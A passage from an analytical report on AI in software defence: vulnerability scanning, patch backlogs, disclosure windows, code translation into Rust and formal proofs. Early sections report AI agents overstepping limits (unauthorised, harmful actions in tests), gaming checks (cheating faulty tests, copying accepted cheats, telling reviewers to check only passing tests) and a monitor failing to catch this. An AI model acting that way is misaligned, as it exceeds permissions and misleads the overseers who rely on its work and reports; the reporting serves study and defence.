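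Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. It found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

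The configuration mistake can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. The Claude models in all these tests ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incidents don't show how often the public versions would behave this way.

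The incidents at both companies support the worry that an agent may put its effort into passing a check instead of doing the work the check is meant to measure. They provide no evidence of an AI withholding defences to prepare for a takeover. But they are only weak evidence against it, because the investigators were looking for harmful actions, and an AI that merely failed to suggest a defence would leave little to find.

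### How cheating spreads between agents

Hardening society would take many agents working together, often building on one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of them cheats. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of which used a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

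When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this first-round cheating to a sentence telling teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

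Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Announcing that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents in the team's chat worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted.

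Cheating could also carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming problems with a faulty test. The results are more relevant to patches than to policy advice, where an agent would have to cheat in some other way.

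Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't show that every Claude model is safe.

### Rules for using AI that may be unreliable

The first rule for software is to keep some tests hidden and accept a patch only after it passes them, as Vaid recommends. A team should also start a fresh agent for each task and keep rejected cheats out of the shared record, although nobody has tested whether removing them stops cheating from spreading.

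Using models from different developers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad patches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of bad patches will get past both, but if they miss the same patches, 10% will. Because different companies may train their models on similar data, a team should test both reviewers on patches with known faults and measure how often they miss the same ones.

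An agent should have only the access its task requires. One that repairs a software library needs a copy of the code, but not permission to change the tests or publish the result. Clear instructions also help. Anthropic had not told its models which systems they could attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the company added clues that it was unauthorised. But Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, so technical limits have to back up the instructions. Agents also need an easy way to report a problem to a person, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that they had none.

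Outside checks are most useful when the developer can't control what the evaluators see or publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully assess such disagreements, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it removed nothing.

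Trust in an agent is probably misplaced if it does much better on visible tests than on hidden ones, or if it finds reasons to continue whatever the evidence shows. It's also a bad sign if a fresh copy of the agent interprets the same evidence differently, or if reviewers approve work they no longer have time to read. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. Teams that use AI for defence can test an agent before problems arise by occasionally giving it a task that nobody can complete honestly, which a reliable agent will report as impossible.

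## Finding and patching software flaws

Near-term AI is better suited to repairing software than to most other defensive work, because engineers can test a patch before they rely on it. But AI now finds flaws so quickly that how much safer the software becomes depends on later steps, such as patching. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source programs, and the programs' maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched 629 of them.

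### From a scan to an installed patch

| Step | What AI does | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Reads the code and looks for weak points | Choosing which programs to scan and what kinds of attack to consider |
| Reproduce | Writes an input or exploit that triggers the flaw | Confirming the result and checking whether someone has already reported it |
| Judge severity | Suggests a rating | Working out whether an attacker could reach the flaw in normal use |
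| Report | Drafts the explanation | Contacting the maintainer and agreeing how many reports to send |
| Write the patch | Proposes a change to the code | Correcting the change or writing a different one |
| Test | Repeats the attack and runs the project's tests | Looking for side effects that the tests don't cover |
| Release | Drafts the notes for users | Approving and publishing the new version |
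| Install | Helps find machines that run the old version | Checking that the update breaks nothing else, and scheduling it |

When a report of a software flaw includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away, according to Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Arapov said AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's are now as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

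Severity is harder to judge because it depends on how people use the program. A flaw in how a program reads damaged files is dangerous in a mail server that opens files from strangers, but matters much less in a tool that opens only its owner's files. Outside security firms gave the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and a project maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would therefore treat many less serious flaws as urgent.

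People also have to check the patches. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received a batch of AI reports from Anthropic in November. He wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A test written by the same AI might miss this mistake, because it could rest on the same misunderstanding.

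### From a competition to commercial tools

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could do the middle steps without human help. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The seven systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

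The challenge showed that AI could scan software and produce a tested patch without human help. But DARPA knew where it had planted the flaws and could score the patches automatically. The teams did not have to convince a busy maintainer to accept a patch, or get anyone to install it.

Google DeepMind's CodeMender, introduced in October 2025, looks for flaws and writes patches. In its first six months, the team sent 72 fixes to open-source projects after researchers had reviewed each one. This is slow, but it leaves the maintainer with less to do. OpenAI introduced an agent called Aardvark in the same month and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. It looks for flaws, tries to trigger them in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. OpenAI also has a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

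### Project Glasswing's first results

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners received access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. The partners searched their own software for flaws, while Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

The first results came out on 22 May in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had listed 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in the open-source projects. Anthropic gave the most detail on the serious ones, meaning those rated high or critical:

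| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 |
| Valid and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the assessed candidates were real flaws, and 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. If the same rate holds for the remaining candidates, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The 530 reports included some that nobody had independently checked, because some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

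Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, more than had reached maintainers. Part of the delay therefore came before any maintainer was involved.

Anthropic expected the number of patches to grow, because most reports were recent, and thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers had released without a public notice. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Several had said they had very little capacity left, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

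Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic. That figure probably understates the true average, because it counts only finished patches. The project was six weeks old, so the slowest repairs were not yet done.

### Owners repair their own code faster

Organisations that searched their own software made much quicker progress. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and judged the rate of false alarms to be lower than that of human testers. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

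By comparison, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted these totals from Anthropic's dashboard at the time.

The 2,100 and the 97 aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic did not say how serious the companies' flaws were or how many more the companies had found and left unpatched. Still, there is good reason to expect a large difference. A company can assign the repair to engineers who already know the code and release the patch when it likes. For an open-source flaw, someone outside the project has to write a convincing report, keep the flaw secret and wait for a volunteer to have time.

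In Anthropic's Claude Security, the AI confirms a finding and drafts a patch, but the company's own engineers must inspect and approve the patch before it is released. Anthropic kept this rule when it moved the tool's scans to the more capable Mythos 5, SecurityWeek reported. A defender choosing where to use AI first should therefore start with code whose owner has engineers ready to review the patches.

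### Testing VulnCheck's criticism

In November the security company VulnCheck reviewed the project's open-source work and concluded that it was overwhelming maintainers with unimpressive findings. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15.

VulnCheck copied its figures correctly, but maintainers had fixed far more than 217 flaws. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger listing each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries marked as fixed, but the dashboard showed 629 patched flaws on the same day, as Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing*. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if the project released a fix after receiving the report, even if the maintainer never replied or published a security notice.

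The other 412 patched flaws are probably in the ledger but still labelled as not fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's full breakdown, in which 217 entries were marked as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not fixed. These add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic said it had reported. One possible reason for the outdated labels is that Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only some time after the patch.

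The same gap existed in September, when Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's reviews, noted that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 flaws in the period for which VulnCheck counted 15. That is almost four a day, 14 times the rate VulnCheck found but less than 2% of the rate at which Anthropic was adding findings.

Neither total includes flaws the partners fix in their own products. Microsoft and Cisco, for example, can find a flaw with Mythos and patch it without it appearing in the ledger. By May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, so these repairs could outnumber all the open-source fixes. But outsiders can't confirm this, because Anthropic publishes no comparable total of the partners' patches.

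VulnCheck also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked as a duplicate matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Unlike the duplicate reports that several people sent to Linux, the ledger's increase from two duplicates to about 1,650 is therefore not evidence that different people found the same flaws. Anthropic did create extra work, because it sent many of the duplicates to maintainers before noticing them.

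Other entries in the ledger provide better evidence of rediscovery. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

VulnCheck also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings turn out to be real. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The percentage can therefore be correct but still be a poor guide to how many reports are useful.

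VulnCheck's main criticism still holds after these corrections. Between May and November, the share of flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anyone running such a programme should track the number of unpatched flaws, since it can keep rising even while more patches come out every month.

### When maintainers do the checking

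By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans a project and sends the findings, without human review, to maintainers who sign up. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner but have to check the findings themselves.

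Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version, across 48 projects. Pogorelec reported that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

The results were very different at curl. VulnCheck reported that the project had rejected 19 of the first 34 reports it assessed, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine undecided. Stenberg later published the maintainers' initial verdicts on all 45 reports. Five described low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs and three described things that were not bugs. The remaining one was the report that had the problem backwards.

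Although 91% of the reports identified a genuine problem, only 11% described a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability.

Anthropic's figure of 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, so VulnCheck was wrong to question it on the basis of the rejections. The rejections also don't contradict the earlier trial, because the trial covered serious findings in 48 projects, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity. People and AI have searched curl many times, so it may have few serious flaws left to find.

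Even accurate reports create work. Thirteen days after the email arrived, curl's maintainers still had 11 of the bugs to deal with. Stenberg noted that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, and that its reports are too long even when the issue is simple. He thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs of reports have already forced curl and another programme to stop paying rewards to people who report flaws.

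Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suitable for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This protects overloaded maintainers from more email, but it also means the service does least for projects with no time to spare, where known flaws are likely to stay open longest. Those projects need people who can write and review patches more than they need another scan.

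### How long to keep a flaw secret

The disclosure window is the time between telling a maintainer about a flaw and telling the public, usually limited to 90 days. Keeping the flaw secret gives the maintainer time to prepare a patch, while the deadline discourages them from ignoring the report. If the maintainer releases a patch earlier, researchers normally publish about 45 days after its release, so that users have time to install it.

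Anthropic is shortening these periods for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Flaws rated high or critical will get 30 days and all others 45, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

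The old limit was based on the assumption that people wrote patches at human speed and that two people rarely found the same flaw. Anthropic believes neither is true any more, because AI can help write the patch and one model can often find what another has found. Under 1% of the older exploits that RAND studied became public within 90 days, so a long window added little risk. If attackers now rediscovered 0.5% of the remaining unpatched flaws each day, they would have found about 14% of the total after 30 days and 36% after 90.

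However, a shorter window protects users only if maintainers can patch flaws faster, for example by using patches drafted by AI. Suppose a project receives 40 reports and can patch ten a month. A 90-day window leaves ten flaws unpatched when the details become public, while a 30-day window leaves 30. If the maintainers are already working as fast as they can, the shorter window will let attackers learn about more flaws before they are patched.

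Anthropic has missed its current deadline for some serious flaws, which it reported to maintainers more than 90 days ago and still has not disclosed. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the 90-day deadline these flaws have already passed is three times as long as the new 30-day one.

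The company has tried to limit the burden on maintainers. It will agree on a sustainable pace before sending one project many findings, and it will include a patch or a temporary protection where it can. It will also negotiate a separate schedule for flaws that nobody can fix in a month, such as those in critical infrastructure or in the written standards that many programs follow. The new limits don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, which make up most of what OSS Scanner sends.

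Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it received so many. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws. Attackers can read the reports too, so this makes sense only for flaws of little use to them, and only if the project can recognise a serious flaw before publishing it.

### From a released patch to an installed one

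Large companies can now release huge numbers of patches. Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 monthly update, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the September update fixed nearly 1,000, about ten times the normal monthly load, and that Microsoft fixed 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. It adds that Microsoft credits language models for the large number of discoveries.

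Microsoft's customers then have to install the patches. Each update combines many of them, so nobody has to install 1,413 one at a time. But a hospital or bank still has to check that an update won't break its other software, and a larger update gives it more to check. Security experts have warned that updates of this size put extra strain on companies' security teams.

Organisations were already falling behind on fixing flaws before AI began finding them on this scale. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of security breaches, which looked at flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Organisations have most reason to fix these quickly, but they had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

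These figures draw on more than a billion repair records, collected over four editions of the study and contributed by the security company Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). One likely cause of the decline is that the typical organisation had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than the year before.

A later study by the financial analysis company Moody's found that flaws known to be exploited took a median of 87 days to patch, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, October 2026). The two studies may have covered different organisations and used different methods, so the higher number doesn't prove that the delay doubled within months.

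The security company Detectify found that between 86% and 97% of open critical and high flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). This suggests that firms leave some serious flaws unfixed for a very long time. But the figure counts only flaws that are still open, so it doesn't show how long most flaws take to fix. Suppose a firm discovers ten flaws every month, repairs nine of them within a week and never repairs the tenth. After two years, almost all its open flaws will be old.

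The installation delay also affects the choice of disclosure window. Suppose a maintainer releases a patch 14 days after a report. Under Anthropic's new policy, the full details can come out on day 44. An organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch, which is Verizon's median, would finish on day 57, leaving attackers 13 days to use the details against it. Under the old policy, the details would have come out on day 59, two days after the organisation finished. Some attackers won't wait for the details, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch changed.

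Software makers can shorten the delay by making updates automatic where a failed update would do little harm. For hospitals and power stations, where an interruption could be dangerous, it is better to try the update on a few machines first and have a way to reverse it. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These measures give some protection while a patch is late and against flaws nobody has found yet.

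## Rewriting code and proving it correct

A patch usually removes one flaw, but larger changes to a program can protect it against many at once, including ones nobody has found. Rohlf (2026) argues in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* that patching alone scales poorly, because fixing even a critical flaw reveals nothing about the flaws that remain.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 unknown vulnerabilities, and 700 of them are errors in how it uses memory. A team that finds and patches 100 a year would need ten years to remove them all, even if new code added no more. Rewriting the program in a language that prevents memory errors would remove nearly all of the 700 without anyone having to find them. But the rewrite costs more at the start and can introduce new mistakes.

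Defenders have four main options, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Option | Effect on unknown flaws | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature or restrict access to it | Attackers can no longer reach flaws in that code | Few or no users need the feature |
| Isolate a component | An attacker gains less from a flaw | The component reads data from strangers, and nobody can replace it soon |
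| Translate the code into a memory-safe language | Most memory errors disappear, but errors of logic remain | The code is old, exposed to attack, widely used and well tested |
| Prove the code correct | The code can't depart from its written specification | The code is small, changes rarely and would do great damage if it failed |

It usually makes sense to start at the top, since nobody has to isolate, translate or verify code that the team has already deleted.

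### Removing what nobody needs

Rohlf describes a study in which Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. According to *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026), Claude covered more than five million lines of code and listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected a security control. It looked for code that attackers could reach but the default setup didn't need, settings that weakened each other, and complex code that ran before a security check. It reported 493 issues.

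Eleven of the projects were supposed to restrict some functions to logged-in users. All eleven had code that people could reach without logging in, and Claude counted 93 places where this exposure was unnecessary.

Claude also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning. In 94 of them, one setting switched off a security control. *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a mistake that four unrelated projects had made. An administrator could block a computer by name, but if the server wasn't set to look up names, it compared the blocked name with the visitor's numerical address. The two never matched, so the server let the visitor in. Another program had a 21-year-old conflict in which a setting meant only to delay a check of visitors' certificates cancelled it.

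OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, let strangers reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental cryptographic algorithm even when an administrator had excluded that algorithm. This happened because the program processed a visitor's key before checking whether it allowed keys of that type. Anthropic supplied patches, and version 10.5 moved the check earlier. Claude then found two gaps in the change, one of which let a visitor misstate the key's type.

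The 493 issues should not be counted as vulnerabilities, because Anthropic said that the code exposed before login was not immediately exploitable on its own. Finding and fixing such issues is still a good job for near-term AI, because an engineer can confirm a finding by trying to reach the code, and the repair may only require moving a check or changing a default. Operators can often switch a feature off without waiting for a maintainer. They first need to look at a long enough period of use, because a feature for restoring backups may go unused for a year and then be essential.

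### Isolating what has to stay

Isolation restricts what a piece of code can access while letting people keep using it. OpenSSH has long given very few permissions to the part that handles connections from users who haven't logged in, and a smaller, more trusted part carries out sensitive requests for it. Since 2021, Firefox has isolated several third-party libraries, including its spell checker, so that a flaw in one shouldn't expose the rest of the browser's memory.

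An attacker then needs a second flaw, in the barrier. If an attacker has a 50% chance of exploiting the component and a 20% chance of getting through the barrier, the chance of doing both is 10%, provided the two are independent. A strong AI that is good at one is probably good at the other, so the real protection may be weaker. Setup mistakes can also remove the protection, as when Anthropic accidentally left its supposedly isolated test systems connected to the internet.

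Isolation is a sensible first step for a component that decodes images or reads documents from strangers. It needs much less new code than a rewrite and can stay as a second defence after the component is rewritten.

### What memory safety prevents

A memory-safe program can read and write only the memory set aside for the data it is using. Without this protection, a visitor to a server could send the word "bird" and ask the server to repeat it, but give its length as 40 letters. Suppose the server stores "bird" next to a password. The language C doesn't check the length, so a program without its own check sends back "bird" and the next 36 characters in memory, including the password. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL worked this way. In Rust, a newer language, the program stores the word's real length with it and stops instead of reading past the end. Rust's compiler, which turns source code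 into a runnable program, also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it.

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry) cites an estimate that around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code are memory errors. Rust is designed to prevent these, but it doesn't prevent errors of logic, such as giving the wrong person access to a file. Programmers can also mark parts of a Rust program as "unsafe" to allow operations that the compiler can't check, so a translation that is mostly unsafe code gains little.

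### TRACTOR and The Great Refactor

DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme aims to automate the translation and produce Rust as good as a skilled developer would write. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that one team, led by several universities, received $5 million to combine language models with formal methods. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a simpler design that puts memory safety and correctness first and improves style later.

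MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria, roughly in order of importance: whether the Rust program behaves like the original, how safe it is, how fast it runs and whether it reads like normal Rust. The laboratory has released two sets of small test programs and three larger projects. The largest, a modified version of the Git library libgit2, has around 100,000 lines.

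Safety is hard to score automatically. One team's tool produced a safe function and an unsafe "wrapper" that was supposed to pass requests to it. The wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function. Someone reading only the safe function would have thought the translation had succeeded.

Bradley and Sastry want to move code translation from research to production. Their proposal, published by the think tank Institute for Progress, would create a non-profit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. They estimate that this would cost about $100 million over five years and save $2 billion. They chose Rust partly because the translated code would be easier to prove correct later.

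The savings depend on how many vulnerabilities the code contains. Bradley and Sastry assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and each repair costs $3,000. Removing one vulnerability therefore saves about $27,000. If 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, total savings reach $2 billion only if the code has roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines. Ozment and Schechter measured a rate about 150 times lower in OpenBSD. At that rate, the project would save about $12 million, much less than it costs.

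The OpenBSD rate is a minimum, so $12 million is probably too low. A few disasters could also matter more than the average. Bradley and Sastry put the cost of Heartbleed at $500 million or more, so preventing one such flaw would repay the project five times over. The case for the proposal is therefore strongest for libraries where a single flaw could be that expensive.

The staffing plan looks less realistic than the price. The 15 Rust engineers checking the translations would each have to approve about 1.3 million lines a year for five years, which is around 5,800 per working day, or 12 a minute. Microsoft has an even higher target of one million lines per engineer per month, which *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls dangerously naive. At either speed, people could read only a small sample, and automated checks would have to catch almost every mistake.

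### How well AI translates C into Rust

AI can already translate whole programs cheaply. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called Reboot on six interpreters (programs that run code in other languages) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Reboot first strips an interpreter down to its simplest working version and translates that. It then restores one group of features at a time, testing each result before continuing.

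Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed one to eleven short interventions by a person. At those prices, the AI's share of translating 100 million lines would cost roughly $6 million to $13 million. The Great Refactor budgets $5 million for it.

All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests it had not been given. Most ran more slowly than the originals, with a typical test taking about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

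The security results were better. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into one interpreter and translated it. Reboot's version eliminated 14 of them and turned four into less dangerous failures, such as a crash. The remaining two could let an attacker crash the program by exhausting its memory for nested calls, which Rust doesn't prevent.

Working in stages also discouraged cheating. When the researchers asked the agents to translate the largest interpreter in one step, the translating agent ran the original C program instead of replacing it. In a second attempt, the managing agent told the reviewers to check only the tests that already passed.

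Other translators have made mistakes that their own checks missed. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models and re-tested the 11 whose original code and translations had both been released in a form he could run. He found defects in the translations from all 11. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

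One function should have calculated n(2n − 1) but calculated n², so it returned 9 rather than 15 for n = 3. A command that should have printed the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 of them, the check had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would have exposed the defect.

The true number of defects is probably higher. When Hassnain planted bugs in translations to check his own tests, the tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. A reported success rate therefore means little unless somebody has tested the check behind it. His results cover research tools built at different times, so they don't show how often the newest models fail.

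A team that translates code with AI therefore needs more than hidden tests. It should also compare every output with the original program's, plant known bugs to see whether the checks catch them, and run the old and new versions side by side for a while before switching. Bradley and Sastry add that maintainers need enough Rust expertise to look after the translated code. The same concern came up in the forum thread *AI and Rust triggers*, where a user asked who would fix the bugs in the JavaScript toolkit Bun. According to a press report quoted in the thread, Bun had replaced its old code with a million lines of Rust in a single change.

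Translating all old code may be unnecessary. Google reduced the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety bugs from 76% to 24% over six years, mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages rather than rewriting old code. A team with a small budget can do the same and translate only the old code exposed to outsiders.

### How a proof works

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that code meets a written specification. A simple function to verify is one that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns a if a is greater than b, and b otherwise.

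1. The specification describes the result, r. It must be at least as large as a and at least as large as b, and it must equal one of them.
2. The proof covers both cases. If a > b, the function returns a, which is larger than b and equals a. If a ≤ b, it returns b, which is at least as large as a and equals b.
3. The checker is a program that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and that no case is missing.

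Tests can't give the same assurance as a proof. If a and b are 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

The best-known proof of a large program concerns seL4, a kernel designed to isolate the other programs on a computer from one another. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, or 2.3 per thousand lines. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and the remaining 11 come to 1.3 per thousand lines.

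### What AI changes about the price

In early tests, AI's success at writing proofs depended heavily on the programming language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models specifications and asked them to write code and prove that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver does much of the proving, but on 27% in Lean, where they had to supply more of the steps. Most of the tasks were much smaller than a kernel.

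Existing systems are harder to prove correct. *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?* (Qin, Du et al., 2025) found that models could prove about 38% of the theorems in a file system that people had already verified. Proofs about the seL4 microkernel also use many methods and intermediate results specific to that project, which general models rarely see in training. To help with this, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a model trained to propose each proof step with fixed rules that repair its mistakes.

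Computing costs are small compared with salaries. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) compares two AI agents on proofs that include conditions taken from verified programs, with a $3,000 limit on the more expensive agent. The Great Refactor's budget allows about $308,000 a year for a verification expert, including benefits and taxes, so $3,000 pays for roughly two days of an expert's work.

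At that salary, seL4's proof would cost about $700,000 per thousand lines. If a new project could reuse the tools and AI did 90% of the remaining work, people would spend about 0.13 person-years per thousand lines, at a cost of about $39,000. The 90% is only an illustration, but even with this reduction of about 95% in cost, proving 100 million lines would cost $3.9 billion, not counting the AI.

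Proofs therefore make the most sense for small components that protect many others, such as kernels, cryptographic libraries and isolation barriers. If proofs keep getting cheaper, they would strengthen Buterin's claim that software security ultimately favours defence.

### What a proof leaves out

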